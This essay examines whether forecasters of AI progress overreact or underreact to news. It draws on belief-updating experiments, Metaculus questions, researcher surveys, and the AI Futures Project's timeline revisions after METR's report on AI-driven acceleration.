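| Chance of a switch per draw | Share of main color in each bin | After one blue ball | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 96% | 99.7% |

Participants' answers varied much less between conditions than they should have. People focused on the balls and neglected the system that produced them, so they overreacted when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and underreacted when switches were frequent and the balls informative.

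Most AI test scores are noisy, and lasting changes in the rate of progress are uncommon. Under these conditions, Massey and Wu's results imply that forecasters will usually be too quick to announce a new trend after one surprising score. But a forecaster who has good measurements and thinks the pace of AI has already changed more than once since 2024 is more likely to react too slowly.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. Their explanation is that people know which way to update but are unsure how far, so they treat all news as roughly average in strength.

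Suppose a forecaster thinks news is typically worth one bit of evidence, and always estimates a signal's worth as halfway between one bit and its true value. If they start at 50%, a weak signal worth 0.2 bits should move them to 53%, but they treat it as 0.6 bits and go to 60%. A strong signal worth four bits should move them from 50% to 94%, but they treat it as 2.5 bits and stop at 85%.

This predicts that forecasters will overreact to a vivid AI result when it is weak evidence and underreact when it is strong evidence. The 2025 Olympiad gold medal provided about one bit of evidence for distinguishing between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, and much less on some other questions, so overreaction was the greater danger. The 2013 ImageNet scores were much stronger evidence of a lasting speed-up than their publicity suggested, so the danger was underreaction.

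The wording of the question can matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants underreacted to a signal when they had to infer a hidden state, but overreacted when they had to forecast a future outcome from the same information. Someone forecasting AI progress could therefore be too slow to accept that the rate of progress has changed and still change their prediction of next year's score too much. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals, which describes most AI news.

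### Small steps and rare large ones

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to restate their first answer or to make occasional large changes.

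This finding is about forecasters' habits, averaged over many questions, and most news about a typical geopolitical question is minor, so it doesn't imply that a forecaster should respond to every piece of news with a small change. Someone who updates often also has less to correct each time, so their changes stay small when evidence arrives gradually.

A calculation shows how much room there is for large changes. If a forecaster starts with probability p and updates correctly until the answer is known, then

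average total of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

Conservation of expected evidence implies that if a forecast starts at 30%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. A change of one percentage point contributes 0.0001, so a year of weekly one-point changes adds only about 0.005. A single 30-point change contributes 0.09, as much as seventeen years of those weekly changes. A forecaster who never makes a large change will therefore take a very long time to get from 30% to 0% or 100%, which makes sense only if the evidence arrives gradually over decades.

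### Metaculus and AlphaGo

Metaculus had a question in early 2016 on whether an AI would beat a top human Go player that year. The median forecast was about 30% before the news of AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui and about 90% after it. The odds rose from 3:7 to 9:1, a 21-fold increase, or more than four bits.

The rise was large, but the news was major and the match with Lee Sedol was only weeks away. The 30% was also less impressive than it seems, because DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

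Before the match, Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee. The two forecasts can be consistent, because a victory later in the year would also have counted for the first question. But holding both implied that, if AlphaGo lost in March, an AI still had a 72% chance of beating a top player by December. That is high, though DeepMind was improving the program quickly.

AlphaGo won, so a 90% forecast of its victory turned out better than a 30% forecast, and a 64% forecast was on the right side of 50%. One match isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters should have said 50% or 80%.

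Metaculus users were less surprised by a later DeepMind success, AlphaFold 2, though it probably came sooner than they expected. From early 2019 they put the chance of a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes by 2031 at more than 80%. AlphaFold 2 made a major advance in 2020, although it didn't meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough.

### Dates for general AI after the language models

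Language models moved forecasts of general AI much further than AlphaGo had. Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger question about when general AI will arrive, and the stronger one includes a test of robotics. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such forecasts went from fifty years away to five years away as of 2025. If the starting point was around 2020, when the stronger question opened and OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the expected date became about forty years earlier, moving from 2070 to 2030.

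ChatGPT, GPT-4 and many less famous models also came out during that period, so the total can't show how much forecasters updated on any one of them.

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers allow a narrower comparison. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Milestone | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
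| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The first of these dates had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Either the researchers learned far more in 2023 than in the previous six years, or many of them had been slow to react to earlier results and caught up when they could try a chatbot themselves. The experiments make the second explanation plausible, because using a program is more vivid than reading its test scores.

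The exact size of the shift deserves little trust, because people without firm forecasts can easily move them by a decade. Sarma and colleagues point out that rewording a question can change the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the researchers' forecasts moved in 2023. The same survey also put the two milestones 69 years apart, although machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job.

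The median for Metaculus' stronger question should also move later as time passes without a general AI system, even if there is no other news. An undated snapshot of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a median of April 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026 and a 25% chance after April 2038. If October 2026 passed without such a system, forecasters would have to remove the first 25% of the probability. The new median would be the old 62.5% point, which is probably around 2033 or 2034, three or four years later than before.

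In a snapshot of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median forecast is December 2026. The same correction applies to this date, and a forecaster who leaves it unchanged as the months pass is in effect becoming more optimistic about the pace of AI.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few forecasters have explained their revisions as openly as the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, had already moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

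| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a stronger milestone, at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The rows are therefore not exactly comparable, but the date clearly moved later and then earlier again.

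In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The project said this shift came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. One important change was that the project now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the project's dates earlier, bringing Kokotajlo's median forward by about eighteen months and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time horizons METR measures had continued to grow quickly, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

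*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a critique of the update, objects that this second change accounted for around half of the shift and rested on a single word, "impressed". A rough check supports the estimate. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At the old rate of 5.5 months per doubling, that removes almost nine months, or half of the eighteen-month shift. At the new rate of four months, it removes a little over six, or a third.

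Being impressed by a demonstration is some evidence, since experienced users notice things that tests miss. But the experiments suggest that people are likely to give such impressions too much weight, and others can't check them.

The critique also pointed out that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only five days after the update. It proposed that forecasters publish small changes continuously, with a reason for each. A member of the project agreed to consider this but was wary of the extra work. Frequent updates would at least show how far each model had moved the forecast.

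### How the project handled Mythos Preview and Astra

The August 2026 update shows how a forecaster can keep one exceptional model from distorting a trend. The project used *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

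But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in general ability, so the AI Futures Project redid the calculation as if the model had come out when the trend predicted, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

He put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

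| Doubling time | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Staff surveys, uncorrected | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Corrected for Mythos Preview's lead | Late 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |

Treating the model's lead as part of the normal trend would have made the forecast date about six months earlier, a considerable difference for a forecast of less than two years. But correcting for the lead assumes it was a one-time gain, and would have been a mistake if Anthropic's pace had permanently increased.

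The project's dates changed little in August. Someone later asked whether GPT-6 Astra had affected the forecast, and one of the forecasters said it had not, because they already expected a more powerful model every few months.

### The reaction to METR's report

In November 2026, the project made a much larger change to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled.

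METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The assumption that AI would help research only modestly before it could fully automate coding, which had pushed the forecast dates back in December 2025, now looked wrong.

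A result with a probability of 4% can make a hypothesis up to 25 times as probable, so a large revision was not unreasonable in itself. Whether it was justified depends on how reliable METR's estimate was. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3.

Suppose, for illustration, that METR had a 70% chance of reporting a figure like this if the AI-driven speed-up really was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. A forecaster who initially gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 should then raise that to 23%, and would still think the true figure was probably lower. One of the project's methods instead kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up was 1.7. This method gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The project also had evidence besides METR's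 figure, including Anthropic's own records of how much research it had automated.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks many people updated too much. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic probably also increased the computing power it used for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, Anthropic would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

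He also doubts reports that AI had made Anthropic's researchers many times faster. By his calculation, a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When asked about such a trade, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only about 40% of their colleagues to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from that answer that AI speeds up each researcher's work by a factor of about 1.3 and overall progress by a factor of 1.10–1.12.

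Together, the two effects would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is within METR's range but far below its central estimate of two. Tadepalli thinks AI contributed somewhat more than the OpenAI answers imply, which would bring the figure closer to METR's estimate.

Others thought forecasters were correcting an old mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people overreacted but argues that many should have made the same changes months earlier, when the companies themselves were describing the acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

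The size of the update also depended on the question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward. Tadepalli argues that the report provides no evidence about whether superhuman AI researchers could quickly build AI that dominates every other field.

### Were the moves too large or too small?

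Forecasters can partly answer this now by scoring short-term predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

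This suggests that most forecasters had reacted too little to earlier results. However, the evidence covers only one period, and rapid improvement in reasoning models affected nearly every prediction in it. Forecasting errors that share this cause are closer to a single mistake than to many independent ones.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had a similar experience in early 2026. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous best model. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

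The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so forecasters risked overreacting to it. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, close to her January median, but those tasks were harder than the old ones. If horizons on the old tasks had doubled every 3.6 months from five hours in November 2025, they would have reached about 50 hours a year later, well above her 80th percentile. Even with most of the year over, the accuracy of her forecast depends on which tasks are used to judge it.

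Forecasters have also had reason to move their dates later. Ryan Greenblatt had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but had included no very large jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) treated the absence of such a jump as evidence for later dates, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Tadepalli complains that reactions to METR's report were "suspiciously asymmetric", and a forecaster can answer this complaint only with a record of moving dates later as well as earlier.

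Forecasters' dates for general AI have mostly moved earlier since 2020, but this is weaker evidence of repeated underreaction than it seems. If a milestone arrives early, even correct forecasts of an early arrival have to rise from a low probability to 100%, and most of the changes along the way will be upward. Showing that forecasters systematically updated too little would require many separate questions, including some on which the expected breakthrough never came.

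The total of squared changes has the same limitation. A perfect forecaster who starts at 30% contributes at least 0.49 if a single piece of news settles the question as yes, and 0.09 if it settles it as no. The average is 0.21, but the total for any one question can be far from that. Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2027 to late 2029 and back, which may be a sign of excessive movement or a reasonable response to conflicting evidence, and one person's forecasts of one milestone aren't enough to tell which.

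Few forecasting questions about general AI have been resolved, and forecasts still differ widely. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for general AI in a survey from April and May 2026. Its definition required AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will reach a milestone before 2028 that is harder, apart from the condition on cost. The panel answered after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report.

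The coming year will provide some evidence about which forecasters updated too much. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the result favors the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 6, or about 2.6 bits. If it doesn't, the result favors the second by 0.9/0.4, which is 2.25, or a little over one bit.
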